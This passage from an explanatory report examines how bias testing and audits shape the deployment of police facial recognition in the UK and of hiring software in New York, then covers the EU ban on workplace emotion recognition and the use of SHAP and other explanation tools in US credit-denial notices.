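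The forces' complaint had some merit, because detectives treat a match as a lead to check, and some of the leads they lost must have pointed to the right person. But the drop from 56 to 14 percent counts possible matches, not correct ones, so it does not show how many offenders and how many innocent people the higher threshold excluded. Fussey said the reversal raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

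The equality duty did not prevent any of this. The Home Office had commissioned a test, and police chiefs considered its results but gave more weight to the lost leads. On one reading of the Bridges judgment, that might be all the duty requires, although Fussey doubted that the decision would withstand legal scrutiny. Testing made the system fairer for a month, but there was no rule for what should follow a bad result.

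The government responded by buying a different algorithm, which the Home Office said had "no statistically significant bias". It expected to have the replacement working in 2026, but in November 2026 it said that forces would be able to introduce it from 2027. On that timetable, police will have used the biased software for more than two years after their chiefs learned of the problem.

### Essex stops and restarts

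Essex Police suspended its live facial recognition cameras because of a test result. The force had commissioned University of Cambridge researchers, who sent 188 actors past police vans in Chelmsford while the vans' cameras were running. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth, 2026) reports that the system recognized about half of the people on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to recognize Black people than others, and more likely to recognize men than women.

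The software worked better on Black people, the reverse of the usual complaint, so a wanted person who walked past the van was more likely to be caught if they were Black. Matt Bland, a criminologist and one of the researchers, thought this should be investigated further. Under a standard like Virginia's, which set a minimum for correct matches, the same result would count in the system's favor.

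False matches were rare. Black people made up only a quarter of the actors but four of the six people the system misidentified. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If error rates were equal, the probability of four or more of the six being Black would be about 4 percent. This is no stronger evidence of bias than the absence of white people among NPL's seven false matches, which the Met and South Wales Police had presented as showing no bias. The two studies found about the same number of errors but supported opposite public messages, partly because Essex's researchers treated a suspicious pattern as a reason to look further.

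The ICO made the pause public and warned other forces to guard against the same risks. By then at least 13 forces had used live facial recognition. Essex Police said it had worked with the supplier to review the results and seek a software update, and had then obtained a further academic assessment. It revised its procedures and announced that it was confident enough to restart. NPL had meanwhile tested the same technology and also found that it correctly matched Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

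Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the episode a fiasco and said that experimental or potentially biased surveillance had no place on the streets. The episode could also count as a success for testing, because a police force paid for an independent study, published an awkward result and switched off its cameras while it looked for a remedy. The national database's managers did less. But Hurfurt's group wanted the cameras gone, and the remedy could only make them fairer.

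### Human review

When critics bring up false matches, officials usually reply that a person checks every one. After the database's bias became public, a Home Office spokesperson said that police take no further action "without trained officers carefully reviewing results". The government's code of practice on surveillance cameras calls for human intervention before any decision that harms someone. In the Bridges case, the lower court described human review as an important failsafe when it rejected the claim about bias.

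The Court of Appeal did not think it was enough for a person to check the matches, because that has no bearing on whether the force has looked for bias in its software. The judges also pointed out that people make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, and that criminal courts have to warn juries about this.

A reviewer has to tell apart people who look alike. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. A person can confuse two brothers as easily as software can. In another case that Wilding and Booth describe, software mixed up two people of South Asian heritage, and police arrested the wrong one for a burglary 100 miles away,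 in a city he had never visited.

Review by officers can greatly reduce the number of false matches without reducing the relative disparity between races. Suppose that officers reject 90 percent of false matches, regardless of the person's race. This would cut the database's false positive rate from 5.5 to 0.55 percent for Black people and from 0.04 to 0.004 percent for white people. Black people would still be more than 100 times as likely as white people to be wrongly matched. To close that gap, officers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches of Black people than of white people.

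It is hard to know what share officers reject. Mansfield's study left out human review, so its error rates describe only the software, and the number of people police wrongly stop should be lower. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, which is some evidence that review works. But forces made more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, and there is no count of the people officers questioned because of a wrong match.

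### The 2026 court challenge

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court and lost in April 2026. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the case concerned a policy the Met had adopted in September 2024. The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior officers to authorize each deployment.

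The claimants argued that the policy still left officers free to put cameras across large parts of London. The judges disagreed and found its rules materially different from those the Court of Appeal had criticized in 2020. The Met had fixed the problem of officers' discretion by writing better rules. The judges did not rely on bias tests, and did not need to, because Thompson and Carlo made no claim under the equality duty. The judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

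They also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) observes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The court stressed that it was not judging the merits of the technology. Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, nevertheless called the judgment an important victory for public safety and said it had made clear that the force was using the technology lawfully and with strong safeguards. Both claimants said they would seek to challenge the ruling, according to LBC, a British radio station.

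### Independent testing and more cameras

By then the government had begun work on its own law. When it opened a public consultation in December 2025, it maintained that the police could already use face recognition legally. But in the foreword to the Home Office's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, the minister argued that use "at significantly greater scale requires a more specific legal framework". This is an unusually explicit example of a licensing effect, because the minister wanted the safeguards partly so that the police could use the technology more.

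According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, the consultation also noted that any algorithm the Home Office paid for already had to be independently tested for bias. On November 4, 2026, the government proposed extending this requirement to all facial recognition technology that police use. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, a legal code of practice and a new watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to bar a force from using the technology. A new law would also limit live facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present.

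The same announcement mentioned £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to police in England and Wales. In the government's wider response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office expects the law to support as well as restrain the adoption of new biometric and surveillance technologies. The official who oversees police biometrics welcomed the plan but wanted lawmakers to spell out the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

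The government's case rests mostly on arrests. The Home Office says that between January 2024 and September 2025, live facial recognition in London led to more than 1,300 arrests of people wanted for crimes including rape and domestic abuse. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met used fixed cameras instead of vans in Croydon, south London. The cameras led to 173 arrests, and the Met reported that crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier. The arrests are solid evidence that the system finds wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence of its benefits, because comparing an area with its own past cannot separate the effect of the cameras from other changes. Ministers also say that the public supports the technology and that clear rules would serve everyone better than the existing patchwork.

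In a trial at busy London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The system would do very well on a bias test, since one that almost never raises an alert can hardly discriminate. A force could therefore satisfy the proposed testing requirement with a deployment that catches nobody and still scans hundreds of thousands of people.

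Critics object mainly to the scanning itself. Big Brother Watch has described live facial recognition as a tool that turns people into "walking ID cards", and Liberty's lawyer Katy Watts called it "oppressive by design". On this view, the police are checking the identity of everyone in a crowd without suspecting any of them, and equal error rates would not make that acceptable. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) also criticizes the technology's spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation. The group therefore welcomed the consultation, although the government clearly meant to use the new law to expand deployment.

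Police have widened their uses of facial recognition as the number of cameras has grown. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, they used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. The other 79 were on the watchlist so that officers could check on them. The Home Office is also considering live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). This would require a different watchlist but no change to the software or its bias test. In 2020 the Court of Appeal treated the choice of whom to put on a watchlist as a question for published rules, which no measurement of accuracy could settle.

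## New York: bias audits as the condition for using hiring software

The New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, which became Local Law 144 of 2021, covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. They must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

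Employers were already using hiring software legally when the law made bias audits a condition of its use. On paper, this requirement could only reduce deployment, whereas Virginia adopted its accuracy standard as it lifted a ban. But some civil rights groups expected New York's law to help vendors sell more software.

### How the bill changed

The first draft, from early 2020, put the main duties on sellers. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020) explains that a developer would have had to show that its tool had been audited for bias in the past year, and to offer buyers a new audit every year at no extra cost. The audit would have covered every group that the city's anti-discrimination law protects, including older and disabled people. The enacted law requires results only for sex, race and ethnicity.

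The draft would also have let companies keep using software they already owned or had built themselves, as Schwarz (2020) told the council on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union in *Oversight and Regulation of Automated Decision Systems*. The final law closed this gap by regulating use instead of sale, and it required the auditor to be independent. But it did not resolve Schwarz's main objection, that the bill "would give cover to vendors to continue to sell discriminatory systems".

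Twelve organizations made a related point in *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), a letter published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.). They noted that the bill had no penalty for selling or using a tool that an audit had found to be biased, and suggested that the city keep a "banned list" of such tools. In a later S.T.O.P. letter, *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, 13 groups called the bill a "rubber stamp" and asked for a moratorium on all such tools until the city had a workable way to regulate them. The council adopted neither idea. It passed the bill in November 2021 by 38 votes to 4, according to CDIA, a trade association.

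The law applies to software used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined this phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), after two proposals and two public hearings. Under the final rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

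If an employer bases its decisions 40 percent on a software score, 30 percent on a résumé review and 30 percent on a phone interview, the law covers the software. If the employer changes the weights to 33, 33 and 34, the law no longer covers it, although the same software affects applicants almost as much. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, mostly people involved in these audits. Those who knew how the law had been drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Civil society groups had asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers would use it to declare themselves exempt.

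### The impact ratio

Auditors compare groups by their *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 100 of 250 in another, the selection rates are 30 percent and 40 percent. The first group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The second group's is 1, because it has the highest selection rate.

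A ratio of 0.75 would fail the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb by which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool, though other laws might make the employer liable for discrimination.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median for the whole sample, and compares those shares. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked at Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top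 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool can identify good employees. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, given enough applicants. In *Int 1894 testimony*, Raghavan urged the council to require auditors to test whether a tool works equally well for everyone, but the enacted law requires only a test of its impact on different groups. Raghavan also warned that auditors cannot find bias against a group if the vendor has no data on who belongs to it, as is often the case with disabled applicants. In CDT's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), 20 organizations asked the council to protect disabled people, whose employment rate was about 34 percent, compared with 79 percent for others.

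Local Law 144 also doesn't require audits to test for age bias. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved a system that automatically screened out older applicants.

### What employers published

The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers could confirm 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to employers of, for example, warehouse staff.

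The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without an audit might have used no such tool, or decided that its tool fell outside the definition, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The law did reduce deployment at one company, which said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

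Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, but auditors had told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is believable because a bad result can help an applicant win a discrimination lawsuit, while a year of violations costs at most about $547,500, and only if the city notices.

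In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found worse results in a larger collection. They spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53 percent of these had at least one ratio below 0.8. One low ratio is weak evidence against a tool, because an audit reports many ratios, some for groups so small that a few people make a large difference. But employers could publish these results and keep using the software, which confirms that they could meet the audit condition whatever the results were.

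Missing data makes even the good ratios doubtful, since 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, the ratio is 0.9. But if another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues used this method and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They concede the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28 percent.

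Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law's rules allow "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so it did not measure bias in the hiring software.

### Weak enforcement, and a change in 2026

In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticized how the department handled complaints and reviewed companies. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one. DiNapoli's announcement, reposted by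 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In 2026 it came under more aggressive leadership. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. The firm advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools.

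Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not require employers to stop using a tool with a bad result, and it would not reach employers who let people play the predominant role in decisions. State legislators have proposed bills that would close that loophole and let applicants sue both employers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. In Illinois, by contrast, the human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). That rule covers the software's effect on applicants, whether or not anyone has audited the software.

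### HireVue's audit

HireVue, a Utah company that sells software for video interviews, commissioned a bias audit before any law required one because it needed good publicity. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had complained to the FTC about HireVue's claims that it could measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", calling the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

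The auditor was ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote the skeptical book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product line: ready-made assessments for recent graduates and other early-career applicants. The software analyzed recorded answers and simple games, scored each applicant on eight qualities such as adaptability, and ranked them. The lowest-ranked applicants were rejected without an in-person interview.

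ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff, a client, a researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then worked with the company on a list of concerns and remedies. It did not examine the assessments HireVue built for individual clients, and it took the company's word that the remedies were in place.

Before the audit, HireVue set aside about 5 percent of videos for a person to score. The rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". The audit led HireVue to score these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to a human reviewer but did not necessarily make their scores fairer.

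HireVue announced the results of ORCAA's audit in January 2021 (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA had written that "the assessments", meaning the ones it had examined, "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted the sentence but replaced "the" with its own name in brackets, which made the finding seem to apply to all its assessments. It also called the audited case "representative", although ORCAA had warned that it might not be. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), HireVue defended the word by saying that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates took.

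Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had seen the audit, called HireVue's statement misleading. In an article reposted by Low (2021), he objected that ORCAA had not examined the assessments that had drawn criticism, including those that used facial analysis. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that other people could read the audit only after signing a legal agreement.

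HireVue said in the same announcement that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the company made this change in March 2020, before the audit began, though readers of the announcement could easily have concluded that the audit led to it. Older assessments lost the feature only as they came up for annual review, which was still happening in December 2020. HireVue said that language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added significant value, while EPIC emphasized its own complaint and the public outcry. Both probably mattered, since HireVue had little reason to endure public criticism over a feature that added little.

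HireVue's tools later became subject to Local Law 144 audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audit reports on these tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some results. The rules let employers pool their data, so a company's report may mostly describe people who applied elsewhere.

### Audit washing

Critics call it *audit washing* when a company uses a narrow or weak audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence warrants. Gerchick and colleagues found several possible examples. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and had never published a "fail". Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company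 that monitors AI for bias, accused HireVue of turning ORCAA's careful analysis into "marketing collateral" and undermining the whole field.

Companies choose and pay their auditors, which adds to the suspicion. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to a clear precedent in other fields for auditors being compromised by this arrangement. Auditors may also have discretion over the data under Local Law 144. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

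Auditors reply that a narrow audit is better than none. ORCAA noted that most companies never commission an independent audit, and credited HireVue for doing so voluntarily. It added that documented software is easier to check than recruiters' private judgments. This is fair, because no law requires an audit of the recruiters the software replaces. Another auditor compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the better ones. Some auditors had seen clients move from denial to despair to acceptance as the results came in, and thought the process had made staff more willing to question how their company used AI.

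Whether the auditors are right depends on what would have happened without the audits. If employers would have used the same software anyway, as they did in New York before the law, even a poor audit adds some information and occasionally leads to a repair. An audit does harm if it persuades hesitant employers to buy a bad tool or takes the place of a stricter rule. The 13 groups that wanted a moratorium feared it would replace a stricter rule, but a council that passed the weaker bill 38 to 4 may never have been close to adopting one. There is also little evidence that audits have persuaded hesitant employers to buy bad tools. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination, because nobody knows how many employers use these tools.

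### The European ban on emotion recognition at work

The European Union, like New York, allows most recruitment software under conditions. Its AI Act classifies such software as high-risk and imposes duties such as human oversight, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents as compatible with careful bias auditing. But Article 5 of the act bans outright the sale or use of AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces or schools. A vendor selling such software would break the law even if the software had an impact ratio of exactly 1 for every group.

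The act's preamble gives two kinds of reasons. One is doubt about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the other is the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Better research might resolve the scientific doubt, but it would not change the imbalance of power, because an applicant who needs a job can hardly refuse to have their face analyzed, however accurate the analysis is.

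The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The exception is narrow under the European Commission's guidelines, so an employer may not use it to monitor stress levels in general. The act also does not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so systems that detect when a driver is falling asleep can be allowed. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not apply to software that judges an applicant's mood from a written transcript.

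The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the act's penalty rules since that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban protects job applicants as well as employees. It would clearly cover software that rated a candidate's enthusiasm from facial expressions. A vendor that used the same expressions to score "adaptability" could argue that it was measuring a skill, not an emotion. No audit can lift the ban, but its effect still depends on how regulators define what it covers.

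## Credit scoring: explanation tools and the duty to give reasons

American credit law gives each rejected applicant a right to know why, whereas New York's law gives the public figures on how hiring software treats groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific, principal reasons. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. The official commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the regulation discourages listing more than four reasons.

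A traditional scorecard makes it easy to explain a rejection, because it awards points for each item and anyone can see where the applicant lost the most points. A machine learning model may combine hundreds of items in ways nobody can understand. No federal law bans such a model, but a lender that cannot say why it rejected someone breaks the law. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that many lenders had avoided machine learning, or used it only in limited forms, because they were unsure whether they could trust the models and comply with the rules. A tool that produces reasons removes much of that obstacle.

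### The Bureau's circulars and their withdrawal

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The circular barred lenders from using a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and did not accept failure to understand their own methods as a defense. Because explanation tools only approximate a model, a footnote required lenders to validate the tools' accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

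The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the agency's sample checklist of common reasons if it was not the real one. If an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

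The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, and it said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports that the agency did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

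The withdrawal had a limited effect. The circulars were policy statements for enforcement agencies and never bound lenders. Most of their content came from the Act and Regulation B, which still require specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB rewrote parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the three major changes that NCLC lists do not include a change to the duty to give reasons. The withdrawal mainly removed the explicit warning that lenders must validate their explanation tools.

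### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is an increasingly common way to find the reasons for a credit decision. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's output among its members. SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's score and a comparison score, called the *baseline*, among the model's *features*, the pieces of information it uses about the applicant.

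Suppose the baseline is 700. Substituting the applicant's income alone lowers the score to 680, and substituting the applicant's debt alone lowers it to 640. Substituting both lowers it to 600. The separate losses come to 80 points, but the applicant lost 100, because a low income and a high debt are worse together. SHAP divides the extra 20 points by introducing the features in every possible order and averaging each feature's effect on the score.

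| Order | Points lost to income | Points lost to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 20 (700 to 680) | 80 (680 to 600) |
| Debt first, then income | 40 (640 to 600) | 60 (700 to 640) |
| Average | 30 | 70 |

The lender would list debt as the first reason and income as the second.

For *n* features, let *v*(*S*) be the score when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The share of feature *i* is a sum over every set *S* that does not contain *i*:

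φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. The second is the change in score when *i* joins them. The features' shares always add up to the whole gap. A model with 652 features has about 10¹⁹⁶ possible sets *S* for each feature, so in practice software has to estimate the shares.

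The choice of baseline can change the reasons. Suppose an applicant scores 600, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 640. Someone with average income and average debt scores 700. Compared with that person, the applicant loses 60 points for debt and 40 for income, so debt is the main reason for the denial. The lender could instead compare the applicant with someone who only just passed, and who has an average income but the same debt as the applicant. The gap is then 40 points, all from income, so debt is no longer a reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

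Why someone scored below average and why they missed the cutoff are different questions, so both answers are correct. Blattner and colleagues point out that the commentary to Regulation B lets lenders use either comparison.

Lenders then have to turn the shares into reasons people can understand. Upstart, an online lender, adds up the SHAP values of similar features and ranks the groups by how much they hurt the application, according to its *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*.

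### Testing the tools on rejected applicants

Blattner and colleagues tested explanation tools in a study for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, in collaboration with Stanford's business school. JPMorgan Chase was among the funders. Using credit bureau data on people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012, the researchers trained models to predict who would default within two years. They trained two simple models with 44 features, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and two complex models with 652 features, a larger neural network and a collection of decision trees built with XGBoost.

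The researchers then selected 3,000 applicants with more than a 10 percent chance of default according to the XGBoost model, and treated them as rejected. Five companies ran their tools on these applicants, and the researchers added four open-source versions. Each tool had to identify four features behind each rejection.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the rejections, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they found the applicant most similar to the rejected one on the four named features. If those features explained the rejection, the model should have rejected this "neighbor" too. In the second, they changed the four features in each rejected applicant's favor and counted how many applicants the model then approved. The table gives average results for the complex models.

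| How the tool chose four features | Neighbors the model accepted | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in predicted risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, scores many data points, gives the most weight to those near the applicant, and fits a simple, usually linear formula to the results. It did little better than chance on the complex models but much better on the logistic regression, perhaps because that model is itself close to linear.

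Performance also depended on how a tool used SHAP. The four best tools named the features that most raised the predicted risk. Two others ranked features by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. With one of these, the model accepted 24 percent of neighbors. A lender could therefore use a well-regarded method and still give applicants poor reasons.

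Even with the best tools, most applicants stayed rejected after the four features changed. This shows how little four reasons can convey about a model with hundreds of features. The reasons could still have been correct, because many applicants were far from approval and each feature had little weight in the model.

The companies also had to propose changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. They proposed an average of eight changes for the logistic regression, which then approved 80 percent of applicants, and 62 for XGBoost, which approved 36 percent. Many of the changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. For about a third of applicants, the reasons for rejection and the proposed changes had no feature in common, although some of the features may have measured similar things. The law does not require lenders to tell people how to get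 approved, but Congress wanted the notices to help people improve their credit.

### When the tools disagree

The reasons an applicant receives also depend on which tool the lender uses. For the complex models, pairs of the nine tools agreed on an average of only 0.7 of the four reasons, and two of the best SHAP tools agreed on 1.8. Sorting the features into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance, raised this to 2.3, and sorting them by type of loan raised it to 3.1. Lenders can therefore make the tools agree more by using broader categories, but the notices become less informative. A reason like "mortgage" explains very little, and the CFPB had objected in 2023 to reasons that were too broad.

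Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that leading explanation methods often conflict, and that data scientists have no principled way to choose between them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically.

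*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also defends the tools, arguing that different methods often calculate different quantities, so nobody should expect them to agree, and that disagreement reveals a fault only when the baseline and other settings match. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline, as debt did in the example above. This is a good answer to the charge that the tools malfunction, but it helps applicants less, because they get one list and do not know which settings produced it.

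Another proposal, in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. A lender could then show a regulator consistent explanations, but they would not necessarily be more accurate, since two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### Simple models and access to credit

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, rather than explain complex ones afterward. If an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. Rudin also argued that readable models often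 predict about as well as complex ones when the data consists of meaningful items, as a credit report does.

Rudin's argument applies most directly to tools like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. SHAP values do add up to the actual score, but a notice that lists only the top four omits the rest. According to *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, scorecards and other readable models remain the default in consumer lending because regulators can check them line by line.

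The FinRegLab study gives some evidence against Rudin on accuracy. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, the XGBoost model gave the defaulter the higher risk score 87 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the logistic regression. But the researchers had put less effort into tuning the simple models. Companies also supplied six models, including one with only 20 features that its maker had designed to be transparent. The study anonymizes the companies' results, but even the worst of the six models scored 84 percent, so the transparent model closed at least part of the gap.

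Better predictions could widen access to credit by identifying more people who would repay. The complex models also had smaller gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants than most of the simple models, though the gaps were large in all of them. If these results hold in real lending, a rule that barred complex models because their explanations are imperfect could hurt some of the people the law is meant to protect.

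Zest AI (2025), which sells lending software, describes the case for "interpretable" models as an attempt by older companies to sway the industry. It also warns that inferior explanation methods, unlike its own, can lead to inaccurate notices.

However, the evidence on access has a large gap. Of the 337,737 applicants in the study's test data, 108,015 had no recorded outcome, mainly because lenders had rejected them. The researchers could not measure accuracy for applicants who had not received a card, and whether a model widens access depends on how well it predicts for them.

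It is also unclear how much deployment the explanation tools made possible. The hesitation Blattner and colleagues describe suggests that the duty to give reasons was a barrier. But lenders could also constrain a complex model to make it easier to describe, for instance by requiring predicted risk to rise whenever debt rises. Without SHAP, more lenders would probably have used constrained models or kept their scorecards.

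### Correcting errors and detecting discrimination

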